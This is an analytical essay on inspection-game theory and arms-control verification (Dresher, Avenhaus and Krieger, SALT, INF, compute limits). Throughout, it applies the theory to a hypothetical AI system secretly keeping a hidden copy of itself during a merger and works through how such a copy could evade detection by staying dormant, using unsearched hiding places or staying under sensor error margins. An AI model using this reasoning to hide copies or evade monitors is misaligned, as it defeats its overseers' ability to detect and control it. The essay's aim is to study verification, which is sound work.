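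B can also look for a running copy, because it needs chips and chips can be counted. Suppose inspectors have registered all of the world's one million AI chips (an invented figure) and can tell with certainty what each one is doing. If a hidden copy uses 1,000 chips, B needs to check about 2,300 for a 90 percent chance of finding it. If the copy uses eight, B needs to check about 250,000 for the same chance.

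B could therefore set its own significant quantity of computing power and aim to catch a copy before it reaches that amount. The amount would have to be small enough that a copy below it could do little harm, and current proposals are not designed to detect amounts that small. Baker and colleagues concentrate on uses that need thousands of chips for months. They expect power sensors to miss smaller uses, which fall within the sensors' margin of error. In a data centre with 100,000 chips, a meter accurate to 1 percent could not show whether 500 of them were doing something else. Whistleblowers would not help much either, because small operations need few people, and a copy of A might need nobody at all.

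Baker and colleagues think that security features inside the chips, or devices that read the data passing between them, might eventually close this gap. A could encrypt its files so that only monitored chips could run them. Scher and Thiergart suggest monitoring every copy of an AI model by preventing its files from leaving a data centre and watching that data centre closely. Either method would have to be in place before A could send a copy out, and it is not clear why A would have accepted such controls years before anyone proposed a merger.

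That leaves indirect signs, such as unexplained power use, network traffic, spending or behaviour. Suppose each of these four signs has a 15 percent chance of revealing an active copy and a 1 percent chance of raising a false alarm. If B investigates whenever any sign appears, it detects 48 percent of active copies and has a false-alarm rate of about 4 percent. If it waits for two signs, false alarms almost disappear, but it detects only 11 percent of active copies. These figures assume the signs are independent, but an agent that is careful about its spending is probably careful about its network traffic too. In the worst case, the same copies escape every sign, and B detects no more of them by watching all four signs than by watching one.

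A copy in storage gives off none of these signs, but it also achieves nothing. It would have to acquire computers or money before it could help A's aims, much as a state has to turn spent fuel into metal, and each step gives B or the successor another chance to notice. A dormant copy is also worth less to A. If an active copy would bring A a gain of 10, the penalty is 50, and a dormant copy has one chance in five of ever becoming active, then the dormant copy's expected gain is 2, and the threshold falls from 16.7 percent to 2/52, or just under 4 percent. The copy could wait until the searches stop, so the successor would have to keep looking. Without a list of hiding places, neither B nor the successor can show that its chance of detection is even 4 percent.

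## Inspections over time

A copy that waits in storage until the searches stop would be using a strategy that game theorists have studied since 1962. That year, Dresher analysed how to spread a fixed number of visits over a larger number of periods. In Dresher's game, the inspectee may break the rule once, in any period, or never. It sees each visit, so it always knows how many are left. A visit exposes a violation only if both happen in the same period.

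The inspectee gets a payoff of 1 for an undetected violation, −1 for a detected one, and 0 for complying throughout. The inspector's payoff is the negative of the inspectee's.

### Two periods and one visit

The smallest case has two periods and one visit. The table gives the inspectee's payoff for each pair of choices in the first period.

| | Inspector visits now | Inspector saves the visit |
|---|---|---|
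| Inspectee violates now | −1 | 1 |
| Inspectee waits | 1 | 0 |

If the inspectee waits while the inspector visits, no visit is left for the second period, and the inspectee can violate safely. If both wait, the inspector will certainly visit in the second period, so the inspectee complies.

Let p be the probability that the inspector visits in the first period. Violating at once gives the inspectee an average payoff of 1 − 2p, and waiting gives it p. These are equal when p is 1/3, so the inspectee then expects 1/3 either way. The same calculation for the inspector shows that the inspectee violates at once with probability 1/3. On average, in nine plays, the inspectee gets away with a violation in four, is caught in one, and commits no violation in the other four.

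Larger games can be solved using the solutions to smaller ones. With three periods and two visits, the inspector visits in the first period with probability p. A first-period visit leaves one visit for two periods, which is the game just solved, worth 1/3 to the inspectee. Saving the visit leaves two visits for two periods, which is worth 0. The inspectee expects 1 − 2p from violating at once and p/3 from waiting. These are equal when p is 3/7, and the inspectee's expected payoff is then 1/7.

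For n periods and m visits, where m is smaller than n, Dresher found that the inspectee expects

C(n − 1, m) / [C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, m)],

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i periods out of n. For three periods and two visits, this is 1/(1 + 3 + 3), or 1/7 again. Von Stengel proved a more general formula that allows for any penalty b when the gain is 1. It multiplies each term C(n, i) in the denominator by b raised to the power m − i, so with b = 1 it reduces to Dresher's. The table shows the inspectee's expected payoff. Its last column uses a formula from Avenhaus and Krieger for an inspectee who cannot see the visits and has to choose its period in advance.

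| Periods | Visits | Penalty equal to gain | Penalty nine times gain | Penalty equal to gain, visits unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.09 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.14 | 0.009 | 0 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.82 | 0.47 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 3 | 0.48 | 0.04 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.20 | 0.0007 | 0 |

A heavier penalty shrinks the inspectee's payoff but never brings it to zero. With two periods, one visit and a gain of 1, the payoff is 1/(b + 2), so even a penalty of 98 times the gain leaves the inspectee expecting 1 percent of the gain. This is because the inspectee can always wait, without risk, and hope that the inspector uses up the visits early. If the inspectee cannot see the visits, the ordinary deterrence threshold applies again. With m visits over n periods, the inspector has an m/n chance of visiting in the period the inspectee has picked, and the inspectee complies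 once that chance exceeds d/(b + d). With ten periods, one visit and a penalty nine times the gain, hiding the visits cuts the inspectee's payoff from 0.47 to zero.

### Several violations, and an inspector who commits

In Dresher's game, the inspectee violates either at most once or as often as it can. Von Stengel allows any number of violations, each with its own reward. For instance, a state might steal plutonium in batches and gain the most from the batch that completes a bomb. The game ends when the inspector catches a violation, but the inspectee keeps the rewards from earlier violations.

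With three periods, one visit and a penalty equal to the gain, an inspectee who intends two equal violations has an expected payoff of 0.75, compared with 0.50 for one violation. The inspector visits in the first period with probability 1/4 in both cases. Von Stengel proved that, if the penalty for each violation is proportional to the reward at stake, the inspector's best strategy does not depend on how many violations the inspectee intends, what they are worth, or how many have already succeeded. This matters in practice because an inspector who skips a period usually cannot know what happened in it. Marginal deterrence also recommends roughly proportional penalties.

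The inspector's strategy also favors the last period, because an unused visit keeps deterring the inspectee, which is free to violate once the visit has been used. An inspector with only one visit is equally likely to use it in any period except the last, which is 1 + b times as likely as each of the others. If the penalty is nine times the gain (b = 9) and there are ten periods, the inspector saves the visit for the last period more than half the time.

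If the inspector commits to these probabilities, the inspectee complies while any visits remain. Once the visits run out, it violates in every remaining period, up to the number of violations it intended. In the two-period game, the inspector uses its visit in the first period with probability 1/3, and the inspectee then violates in the second. Otherwise, the inspectee complies in both periods.

The inspectee still expects a payoff of 1/3, but the inspector gains from commitment if it dislikes even the violations it catches. For example, if it loses 1 from an undetected violation and 0.5 from a detected one, its average loss is 2/3 without commitment and 1/3 with it.

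If a treaty fixes the number of visits, the inspectee can tell when it has seen the last one, which is a weakness. Von Stengel suggests that a treaty could fix the overall frequency of visits instead, so that the inspectee could never be sure that no more would come.

### Finding a violation sooner rather than later

In Dresher's game, a violation that the inspector misses in one period can't be detected later. This assumption fits violations that leave no trace or that inspectors must detect by a deadline. *Timely inspection and deterrence* (2001) calls the longest acceptable delay in detection the *critical time*. For plutonium metal, it might be about a week.

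Many violations go on until someone finds them, and every additional day helps the violator. For example, a factory that pollutes a river saves money for as long as it keeps polluting. Avenhaus and Krieger therefore also study games in which the violator gains more the longer a violation goes undetected.

One example comes from European stores of spent nuclear fuel. A full stocktaking at the start and end of each year finds anything that is missing. Inspectors can also check the seals on the casks after three, six or nine months, though in the simplest version of the model they make only one check. The operator can start a violation at the beginning of the year or just after any of the three dates, and it cannot see whether a check has taken place. The table shows the number of quarters before detection.

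| Operator starts | Check after 3 months | Check after 6 months | Check after 9 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the beginning | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| After 3 months | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| After 6 months | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| After 9 months | 1 | 1 | 1 |

An operator who starts just after the check has until the end of the year, so the largest entry in the second row is for the check after three months.

The inspector's best plan is to check after three months with probability 1/3, after six with probability 1/2 and after nine with probability 1/6. The operator's first three options then all last 11/6 quarters on average, or five and a half months, and the fourth lasts only one quarter. If the operator gains d per quarter and pays a penalty b when the inspector finds the violation, it expects 11/6 × d − b. It complies if b/d is above 11/6, or about 1.83. (The gain d is now a rate per quarter, and the penalty is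 certain because the final stocktaking finds everything.)

The ratio would have to be above 4 with no interim check, 1.83 with one randomly timed check, 4/3 with two and 1 with three, so the first check helps by far the most. Randomizing the date of a single check helps only a little. If the inspector always came after six months, the operator would have at most two quarters before an inspection, and the ratio would have to be above 2 instead of 1.83.

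The penalty has to be larger when checks can miss violations. If a check misses half of them, the ratio has to exceed 2.67. In *Unannounced Interim Inspections*, Avenhaus and Krieger (2010) told the European Commission that an inspector can trade reliability against frequency. Their later book gives an example with 100 casks, one of which has a broken seal. To hold the expected delay to two quarters, an inspector can make one check of 84 seals, two checks of 50, or three of 46. The single check involves the fewest seals and trips, but it takes about seven hours at five minutes a seal.

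### The cone of deterrence

If b/d is above 11/6, the inspector does not have to follow the best plan exactly. Many plans keep the expected delay below b/d for every starting date, and any of them is enough. When the ratio is 2, the inspector can choose among the three dates with equal probability or always come after six months. Always coming after three months does not work, because the operator could start immediately afterwards and have three quarters before being detected.

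The game theorist Marc Kilgour named such a set of plans the *cone of deterrence*. The cone grows as the penalty rises, because a heavier penalty leaves the inspector more room for error. As b/d falls towards 11/6, it shrinks to the single plan with probabilities 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6.

That plan therefore lies inside the cone whenever deterrence is possible. If deterrence is impossible because the penalty is too small, the same plan keeps the expected delay as short as possible. Avenhaus and Krieger call it *robust* because the inspector can use it without knowing the gain or the penalty.

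An inspector can use a robust plan to decide when to check, but still has to estimate b/d to know whether the agreed number of checks is enough to deter. The idea is also harder to apply when tests can raise false alarms. In several of Avenhaus and Krieger's models with more than one check, the best plan is robust only if there are no false alarms.

### When the inspectee sees the inspector come

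An operator who can see the check does better to wait for it and start just afterwards than to pick a date in advance. With one check at one of N evenly spaced dates, the ratio b/d then has to exceed (N + 1)/2, which is 2 for three dates. Randomizing doesn't help the inspector in this case, because always checking in the middle does as well as any other plan.

An inspector needs surprise less when a violation leaves a trace that lasts until the next visit. In Dresher's game, announcing the inspection date would be a serious mistake, because the inspectee would violate in another period. It would be a much smaller mistake if the violation were emptying a cask, because a check in June also finds a theft from February.

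Secrecy helps the inspector more when an inspection can happen at any moment. *Imperfect Inspection Games Over Time* (Rothenstein and Zamir, 2002) models a fixed period with one unseen inspection during it and a perfect inspection at the end. If the unseen inspection never makes mistakes, the expected delay in detecting a violation is 1/e of the period, or about 37 percent, compared with 50 percent when the operator can see the inspection. The inspector never comes in the last 37 percent of the period, because an inspection then would prevent little delay, and the operator, knowing this, never starts a violation then either.

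False alarms weaken the secrecy of the check's timing, because an honest operator learns from one that the only check is over. In Rothenstein and Zamir's model, an operator who hears a false alarm violates immediately. If the check misses 10 percent of violations and accuses 5 percent of honest operators, their formula gives an expected detection delay of 41 percent of the period.

Gandhi, Olenski and Shi's *Predictably Unpredictable Inspections* studied American nursing homes, where inspectors arrive unannounced but on a fairly predictable schedule. Homes reduced their efforts after an inspection, when another was unlikely, and increased them as the next one approached. Patient survival followed the same pattern.

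Predictable inspections are sometimes better than random ones. In *Should the Timing of Inspections be Predictable?*, Ball and Knoepfle model an employer who can fire a worker caught shirking on a long project. Predictable inspections are best if the worker's effort mainly brings about a success, and random ones are best if it mainly prevents a disaster. Complying with a treaty is closer to preventing a disaster.

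### One inspector and two inspectees

An inspector who deals with the same parties for years can also use their past conduct to decide whom to inspect next. Harrington's two lists of polluting plants work this way. In 1984 the economist Joseph Greenberg proposed a similar scheme for tax audits with a third list, whose members are always audited and can never leave it. If taxpayers are extremely patient, even a tiny risk of endless audits outweighs the gain from cheating once. The threat of the third list can then make evasion as rare as the authority likes, however few audits it can carry out.

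When inspectees are less patient, the inspector needs a more elaborate scheme. Solan and Zhao's *Optimal Dynamic Inspection* (2017) finds the best one for an inspector who can check at most one of two agents in each period. An agent gains 1 from an undetected violation and loses less than 1 from a detected one. If the loss is 0.7, the deterrence threshold is 1/1.7, or a 59 percent chance of inspection. The inspector cannot check both agents with that probability, so it could deter only one of them if it ignored past conduct.

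In the best scheme, both agents start with the same number of tokens. Each time the inspector checks an agent and finds it complying, that agent gains tokens and the other loses some. The inspector checks the agent with more tokens less often, because that agent has more to lose by cheating. If the inspector catches an agent cheating, it checks that agent in every period from then on.

When one agent runs out of tokens, the inspector checks it 59 percent of the time from then on, just enough to make it comply. The other agent wins and, after its next inspection, gets occasional free periods with no inspection, in which it violates. Between free periods it complies, although the inspector checks it only 41 percent of the time, because it would lose all its future free periods if caught violating.

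The agent that nobody inspects loses tokens even if it has done nothing wrong. This seems unfair, but rewarding agents for uninspected periods would not make them more honest, since a cheat who escaped inspection would get the same reward. *Dynamic monitoring under resource constraints* (Solan and Zhao, 2021) describes this phase as a tournament won by the agent that the inspector monitors more often.

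If the players value each period at 90 percent of the one before, an inspector who always checked the same agent would face a discounted total of 10 violations. Greenberg's three lists reduce this to about 7.5, and the token scheme reduces it to 0.36.

A successor looking for copies of both A and B would also have to divide its searches between two suspects. The token scheme would not help much, because a fruitless search does not show that A left no copy, whereas checking a firm shows whether it complied. The scheme also rewards good behaviour with periods of free cheating, and a hidden copy might need only one such period.

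### A search with no final check

The models of detection time assume a final check that finds everything. Avenhaus and Krieger acknowledge that this is an idealization even for nuclear stores. No such check exists for a hidden copy, and their example with quarterly dates depends on one. In that example, starting after nine months is the operator's worst option because the final stocktaking comes one quarter later. Without the stocktaking, it would be the best option, since nobody would ever find the violation or impose the penalty.

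The successor would have a small chance of finding the copy each year, instead of making one final check. If that chance is 2 percent regardless of what happened in earlier years, the copy has a 36 percent chance (0.98^50) of surviving for 50 years and a 13 percent chance of surviving for 100. The successor also avoids Dresher's problem if there is no last search for the copy to wait for.

Suppose the copy needs T years before it can advance A's aims, for example by quietly earning enough money to build its own factories. If the successor finds it before then, A's side incurs the penalty b. Otherwise, A's side gains d. With a yearly detection chance h, the successor finds the copy in time with probability 1 − (1 − h)^T, and A's side expects to lose by hiding a copy if this probability is above d/(b + d). The table shows how large T must be for the searches to deter A.

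| Penalty compared with gain | 0.5% chance a year | 2% chance a year | 10% chance a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine times the gain | 21 years | 5 years | 1 year |
| Equal to the gain | 138 years | 34 years | 7 years |
| One ninth of the gain | 459 years | 114 years | 22 years |

A copy that could cash in within a month would face almost no risk at any of these rates. Searches therefore work best alongside measures that slow a copy down, such as controls on computing power or on large transfers of money. If such measures doubled the time a copy needed from 17 to 34 years, a 2 percent yearly chance of detection would deter A with a penalty equal to the gain, instead of one 2.4 times as large.

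The calculation treats a gain in 50 years as equal to one today. Suppose instead that A values each year at 95 percent of the one before. If the copy needs ten years and the yearly detection chance is 2 percent, the necessary penalty falls from 4.5 times the gain to 3.5 times, because any penalty would come before the gain and so be discounted less. Solan and Zhao point out that this kind of discounting is equivalent to a game that may end at any time, so it could also represent A's belief that the successor might not last.

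Patience instead makes A easier to deter if the copy can gain early and the successor can still punish it later. Suppose the copy gains d immediately but cannot use it to escape the searches, which continue forever. The successor will eventually find the copy, and a perfectly patient A counts the penalty in full, so any penalty greater than the gain deters it. An A that values each year at 95 percent of the one before counts only about 28 percent of the penalty, so the penalty must be more than 3.6 times the gain.

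If the copy earns the same amount every year until the successor finds it, A's patience doesn't affect how large the penalty must be to deter A, because A faces the same gamble each year. With a 2 percent chance of discovery each year, the penalty has to be more than 49 times the yearly income.

All these figures hold only if the yearly chance of detection stays the same, but a copy can lower it by staying in storage. If searches can find only active copies, a century in storage adds no risk. A copy that then needed five active years would face a total risk of about 10 percent, which deters A only if the penalty is more than nine times the gain. However, the successor would keep growing and improving while the stored copy stayed the same, so after a century the copy might have little chance of achieving anything.

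The yearly chances are also unlikely to be independent. Suppose that a fifth of all possible hiding places are out of the searches' reach, and that searches have a 2.5 percent chance a year of finding a copy hidden anywhere else. The average chance in the first year is still 2 percent, but 26 percent of copies hidden at random would survive for a century instead of 13 percent. A would not hide its copy at random. If it knew which places the searches could not reach, it would use one of them, and the accumulated chance of detection would stay at zero.

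## Deterring the cheat is not the same as reassuring the honest party

If A knows of a hiding place that no search can reach, every search will find nothing, and B still has to decide whether to shut down. The calculations so far have mostly concerned A's incentive to hide a copy. B also has to estimate how likely A is to have hidden one anyway, and how much damage the copy could do. *Assurance* is the honest party's justified confidence that no violation has occurred, and strong deterrence does not always provide it.

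A government that would lose nine times as much from detection as it would gain from cheating has a deterrence threshold of 10 percent, so inspections that detect half of all violations should be far more than enough to deter it. But if its leaders are reckless, or wrongly believe their hiding place is perfect, they may cheat anyway, and half the time they will go undetected.

The reviewer in Vaid's experiment, by contrast, failed to deter many agents but caught nearly every cheat, so an owner of the software would have been well protected.

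### What a clean result is worth

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 counterparts would cheat whatever the odds of detection, and that the rest comply. An inspection with a 90 percent chance of detection catches 90 cheats and misses ten, so 910 counterparts get a clean result. The honest party's remaining risk, that a counterpart with a clean result is a cheat, is 10/910, or 1.1 percent. If the inspection detects only half of violations, 950 counterparts get a clean result, 50 of them are cheats, and the remaining risk is 5.3 percent.

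This is an application of Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence. If π is the share of counterparts that cheat, and there are no false alarms, the risk that remains after a clean result is

π × β / (π × β + 1 − π).

| Share that cheat (π) | 20% detection | 50% detection | 90% detection | 99% detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.8% | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
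| 10% | 8.2% | 5.3% | 1.1% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 44% | 33% | 9.1% | 1.0% |

A 20 percent chance of detection may be enough to deter cheating, but a clean result from such an inspection is weak evidence of compliance. It lowers the estimated probability of cheating only from 10 to 8.2 percent.

Deterrence does help reassure the honest party, because it reduces π. Suppose that 40 percent of counterparts would cheat if nobody inspected them, and that a 20 percent chance of detection deters three quarters of those. After a clean inspection, the honest party's risk of facing a cheat is then 8.2 percent, down from 40. Deterrence accounts for 30 percentage points of that drop, and the clean result for less than two. But the honest party cannot observe how many counterparts the inspections have deterred. It has to infer this from their payoffs, which it may have misjudged.

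How much risk is acceptable depends on the harm. Suppose the agreement makes the honest party better off by g than having no agreement, and an undetected violation makes it worse off by L than having no agreement. If the remaining risk is x, going ahead is worthwhile on average when (1 − x) × g is larger than x × L, which means

x < g / (g + L).

This has the same form as the deterrence threshold, with the honest party's stakes replacing the violator's. If g is 10 and L is 100, the honest party can accept a risk of up to 9.1 percent, so the inspection that detects half of violations is good enough. If L is 1,000, it can accept just under 1 percent, and even the inspection that detects 90 percent of violations is not good enough.

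If one in ten counterparts cheats, the honest party needs a detection probability above 10 percent when the loss is ten times the benefit, 91 percent when it is a hundred times, and 99.1 percent when it is a thousand times. The penalty affects these figures only by changing how many counterparts cheat. The figures are also based on average outcomes, so a party that could not recover from the loss might reasonably want a wider margin.

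### "Adequate" verification

Americans argued about both standards in the 1970s and 1980s, when the Senate was considering nuclear arms treaties with the Soviet Union. American satellites and radars did most of the checking, and what they could detect influenced what the treaties limited. The first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) capped missile launchers rather than missiles or warheads, partly because monitoring was limited, according to the Congressional Research Service (1982).

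The Carter administration defended the next treaty, SALT II, as "adequately" verifiable. The Mershon Center's *SALT II* (1979), a paper Thomas Milburn and Kenneth Watman wrote for a mock Senate hearing in Ohio, defines adequate verification as verification that makes timely discovery likely enough to deter a significant violation. This deterrence standard does not cover insignificant violations.

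Milburn and Watman point out that a new missile has to go through development, testing, production and deployment, and that the United States could watch all four. Even with only a 50 percent chance of noticing each stage, it would miss a secret programme about 6 percent of the time. If an honest party expects one counterpart in ten to cheat, a clean record would leave a 0.7 percent chance that its counterpart is cheating. This calculation treats the stages as independent, but a state that can hide a factory may also be good at hiding tests.

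Harold Brown, Carter's defense secretary, told the Senate that the Soviet Union was in a "double bind". Cheating small enough to hide would have no military value, and the United States would detect cheating large enough to matter in time to respond. If Brown was right, the Senate could be reassured without knowing that the Soviet Union was complying in every detail, because an undetected violation could not do much harm.

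It is hard to decide how much cheating is significant. *The politics of verification*, from a 1985 book by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), describes a proposal to ban the production of nuclear explosive material. Its proponents considered the ban adequately verifiable if inspectors had a reasonable chance of detecting secret production equal to 10 percent of the American stockpile over ten years. That rate, one percent a year, was enough for at least 1,000 weapons. Brown thought that a president who called this adequate would quite likely end up on the front page of the *New York Times*.

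A senator asked Brown how Mrs Brown would react if he told her he had been "adequately faithful". Brown replied that it would depend on the alternative. In the formula above, g and L are likewise measured against having no agreement, so a party with poor alternatives can sensibly accept more risk.

Others, whom SIPRI calls the legalistic school, rejected the idea that small violations are unimportant. They argued that a party that breaks minor rules is testing the other side's resolve and showing how far anyone can trust it. This argument has some merit. A trivial violation may do no damage, but it should raise the honest party's estimate of π, and with it its estimate of the risk that inspectors have missed a serious violation.

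A third group took as its motto a remark by the analyst Amrom Katz: "We have never found anything that the Soviets have successfully hidden." SIPRI objects that this is a tautology, since nobody could have found something that was successfully hidden. No amount of inspection could satisfy someone who demanded proof that nothing was hidden. Katz's remark is a reminder that β is above zero and should be estimated, but it doesn't justify ignoring a clean result. A clean result gives some reassurance unless π was already 100 percent or the inspection could never have found anything.

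Weak evidence barely changes people's beliefs about whether a party is cheating. SIPRI gives the example of missiles that move among a larger number of shelters, some of which the owner opens at random so that satellites can count the missiles inside. Suppose there are 1,000 shelters and the treaty allows 100 missiles, but a cheat would have 120. The owner opens 50 shelters and five contain missiles, exactly the number expected under the treaty. An observer who thought the chance of cheating was 10 percent should lower it to 9 percent, and one who thought it was 90 percent should lower it to 89 percent, so both can say the count is consistent with what they believed.

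Close inspection may not build trust. In an experiment that SIPRI describes, supervisors could watch one worker closely and another hardly at all, and both workers produced the same amount. Nearly all the supervisors then regarded the less-watched worker as more trustworthy, since the other might have worked only because someone was watching. Their inference was reasonable, because compliance under inspection is good evidence that deterrence works but weaker evidence of what the same party would do once inspections stopped.

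### "Effective" verification

The Reagan administration replaced "adequately" with "effectively" verifiable. In a directive, it called strict compliance with every provision fundamental and refused to accept anything less, which is close to the legalistic view. But when Paul Nitze, one of its senior negotiators, defined the new term at Senate hearings on the intermediate-range missile (INF) treaty, his definition was much like Brown's. According to Hafemeister (2005), in *Presidential Report to the Congress*, Nitze said that the United States had to be able to detect any militarily significant violation in time to respond effectively and deny the other side its benefit. In 1992 Secretary of State James Baker added that verification should reveal patterns of marginal violations that posed no immediate risk.

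SIPRI considers the change of word largely symbolic. The two administrations could nevertheless judge the same facts very differently. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a large radar at Krasnoyarsk, in breach of the treaty on missile defences. The Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue* lists it among the most serious Soviet violations. Hafemeister, a physicist who worked on arms control for the Senate, agrees that it was a clear violation but concludes that it would not have significantly helped the Soviet military shoot down American missiles.

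A strict standard also produces more false alarms. In 1987 the United States accused the Soviet Union of a "likely" breach of the treaty limiting the size of underground nuclear tests. American agencies had split three to three, and Reagan broke the tie. The agencies disagreed about how to correct for the geology of the Soviet test site, where an explosion of a given size produced a stronger seismic signal than in Nevada. The correction in use was much too small, so Soviet tests looked larger than they were. After American instruments measured an explosion at the site in 1988, the first President Bush withdrew the charge.

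The INF treaty shows that even unusually thorough inspection can miss missiles. The Soviet Union destroyed all 1,846 of its declared missiles under American supervision. In early 1990 East Germany announced that it was getting rid of some SS-23 missiles, a type the treaty covered. The United States then learned for the first time that the Soviet Union had transferred such missiles to East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria before the treaty took effect. The 72 transferred missiles equaled about 4 percent of the number destroyed. The Americans called the transfer a probable violation of the treaty, though this was disputed. The verification had probably still been effective by Nitze's standard, since 72 short-range missiles hardly changed the balance of power, but not by the stricter standard of assurance that nothing was hidden.

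### After detection

Nitze's definition includes a response, because knowing about a violation does not by itself protect anyone. Iklé (1960) made the same point about deterrence in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, arguing that the risk of detection will not stop a violator who expects the gain to outweigh the consequences. Iklé, who later headed the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, developed the argument in a 1961 article, "After Detection—What?". Roberts (2001) quotes its main passages in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*.

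Iklé distinguished between two military responses. *Restorative* measures return the injured country to the position it would have been in without the treaty, for instance by building the weapons it had given up. *Punitive* measures leave the violator worse off than if it had complied. Iklé thought restoration alone would deter poorly, and summed up the cheat's view as "heads you lose, tails we're even". In the inspection game, restoration makes b roughly zero, so the threshold is about 100 percent.

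For the honest party, the two responses have almost the opposite value. If it detects a violation early enough to restore its position, it loses little, even if its opponent was certain to try. Punishment after the damage is done may deter the next violator, but it doesn't undo the damage. Nitze's test is mainly about restoration, because it emphasizes denying the violator the benefit in time. The Foreign Service Journal (2009) proposes a similar test for any treaty, which is whether remedies could reverse the damage of a violation quickly enough.

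The two aims therefore call for different detection probabilities. SIPRI discusses a seismograph network for detecting secret nuclear tests. Someone who wants assurance might ask for a 90 percent chance of detecting a test, while someone who wants only deterrence might settle for 30 percent. By the threshold formula, 30 percent is enough to deter if the penalty is more than about 2.3 times the gain. But if one state in ten would test regardless, a 30 percent detection probability leaves a 7.2 percent chance that a state with a clean result has tested, compared with 1.1 percent at 90 percent detection.

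SIPRI doubts that calculations like these can settle the matter. It calls game theory "hopelessly inadequate" for real verification problems because the models must simplify so much, and notes that nobody can quantify the political damage of being caught. That is a fair warning about the 7.2 percent, which depends on a guess about how many states are reckless, but the distinction between deterring cheats and reassuring honest parties holds regardless of that guess.

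A treaty can also satisfy one member and not another. Roberts observes that Middle Eastern members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty took little interest in North Korea's violations, and East Asian members took little interest in Iraq's. A secret North Korean bomb imposes a much larger L on South Korea than on Egypt, so inspection results that reassure Egypt may not reassure South Korea.

### When one weapon is enough

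Brown's double bind worked because both superpowers had thousands of warheads. If a country has 10,000 and its rival secretly keeps an extra hundred, the balance barely changes. If both have agreed to keep 200, the same hundred gives the cheat 50% more warheads than its rival, and if both have agreed to keep none, a single hidden bomb makes its owner the only nuclear power.

Jerome Wiesner, an engineer who became President Kennedy's science adviser and wrote the foreword to Daedalus' *Arms Control* (1960), is usually credited with the argument that inspection has to become more thorough as arsenals shrink. The sampling formula shows how steep the increase can be. Suppose a state has 1,000 places where it could hide one warhead each. For a 90 percent chance of finding at least one, inspectors have to check 23 places if it would take 100 hidden warheads to matter, but 900 if a single one would.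 Disarmament leaves fewer declared weapons to count, but it does not reduce the number of possible hiding places. SIPRI's *Verification*, the conclusion to the same 1985 book, accordingly says that the demands on verification were modest "in the present military stand-off".

Terrorism is an extreme case, because one bomb in one shipping container would be a catastrophe. In 2011 Naraphorn Haphuriwat, Vicki Bier and Henry Willis modeled this problem as a game in which a government decides what share of arriving containers to inspect, and an attacker then decides whether to try to smuggle in a nuclear weapon. They found that partial inspection may be enough to deter the attacker if the government can credibly threaten costly retaliation. Otherwise, the government is likely to need something close to full inspection.

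Suppose, with invented figures, that a successful attack is worth 100 to the attacker. A group with no territory might lose only the bomb and a few members if caught, a loss of 5. By the threshold formula, the detection probability must then exceed 100/105, or about 95 percent, to deter the group. If scanners recognize a shielded bomb only 80 percent of the time, even scanning every container would not be enough. If the bomb came from a state that would lose 900 in retaliation, a detection probability above 10 percent would deter the state.

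Retaliation improves the government's assurance only against attackers who fear it. Even if the government is 99 percent sure that any attacker would fear it, the remaining 1 percent may justify a lot of scanning, since L is the loss of a city. Inspection can also reduce what a violator gains. For example, a bomb that its owners must keep moving to avoid inspectors is harder to use, which helps both to deter them and to protect everyone else. *Deterrence of Arms Control Treaty Evasion by Suspect Site Inspections* (1989) sets out a framework for counting the reduced gain together with the chance of detection.

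### Agreements on AI

Proposals for international rules on AI tend to focus on reassuring honest states. Baker and colleagues note that a government may refuse to restrict its own AI projects if it cannot trust others to do the same, because it could fall behind while the danger stays much the same. They look for methods that would work even against states determined to conceal a violation, whom deterrence has already failed to stop. This is why their six largely independent methods matter. One method that detects half of violations may deter most governments, but it takes four such methods, working independently, to reduce the chance of missing a violation to about 6 percent.

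They also separate compliance from safety. Inspectors might prove that a country trained an AI model with fewer than a certain number of operations, but still not know whether models below that limit are harmless. The L in the formula would still be uncertain.

Scher and Thiergart define verification as a way to give one party more confidence in another, and their test for a data centre resembles Brown's double bind. The owner accounts for what its chips have been doing, inspectors check the records, and the owner must then show that too few unverified chip-hours remain for a violation. Small gaps in the records are acceptable if the unverified chip-hours couldn't be used for anything dangerous.

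*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would ban training runs of more than 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for smaller runs above 10^22. If a chip performs about 10^15 useful operations a second, a run at the 10^24 limit takes roughly 280,000 chip-hours. A data centre with 100,000 chips has 216 million chip-hours available in three months, so its owner would have to account for all but 0.13 percent of them to rule out a forbidden run. Records that covered 99 percent would leave room for seven forbidden runs.

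The draft agreement describes assurance that nobody is running secret projects as a key aim, but it allows groups of up to 16 H100-type chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities. At the same speed, 16 chips would need about a week for a run that requires approval and about two years for a forbidden one. A single small group is therefore a limited risk, but the risk would not be limited if many groups managed to work together.

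Scher and colleagues set the limits low because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system, and a limit set too high could do enormous harm. They also expect better algorithms to get more capability out of the same number of operations. If so, the amount of hidden computing power the world can safely overlook will shrink over time, much as the number of warheads does in Wiesner's argument. They therefore propose restricting some research as well as training, and letting the limits change.

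### What B needs to know before it shuts down

In a merger, the detection probability needed to deter A from keeping a hidden copy doesn't depend on how much harm the copy could do to B, as long as A's gain and penalty stay the same. But B needs much more assurance when the possible harm is large than when it is small.

If the worst the copy could do is waste some of the successor's resources, setting B's aims back by 4, B still gains 6 by merging. B then needs no assurance, because it should merge even if it is certain that A will cheat, though deterrence is still useful because it makes the loss rarer. If the copy could set B's aims back by 30, B would end up 20 worse off than if it had stayed separate, so it can accept a risk of up to a third that A has cheated. Quite poor searches might be enough to get the risk that low. If one agent in ten would cheat regardless of the chance of being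 caught, a clean result from a search that detects 20 percent of cheats leaves a risk of 8.2 percent.

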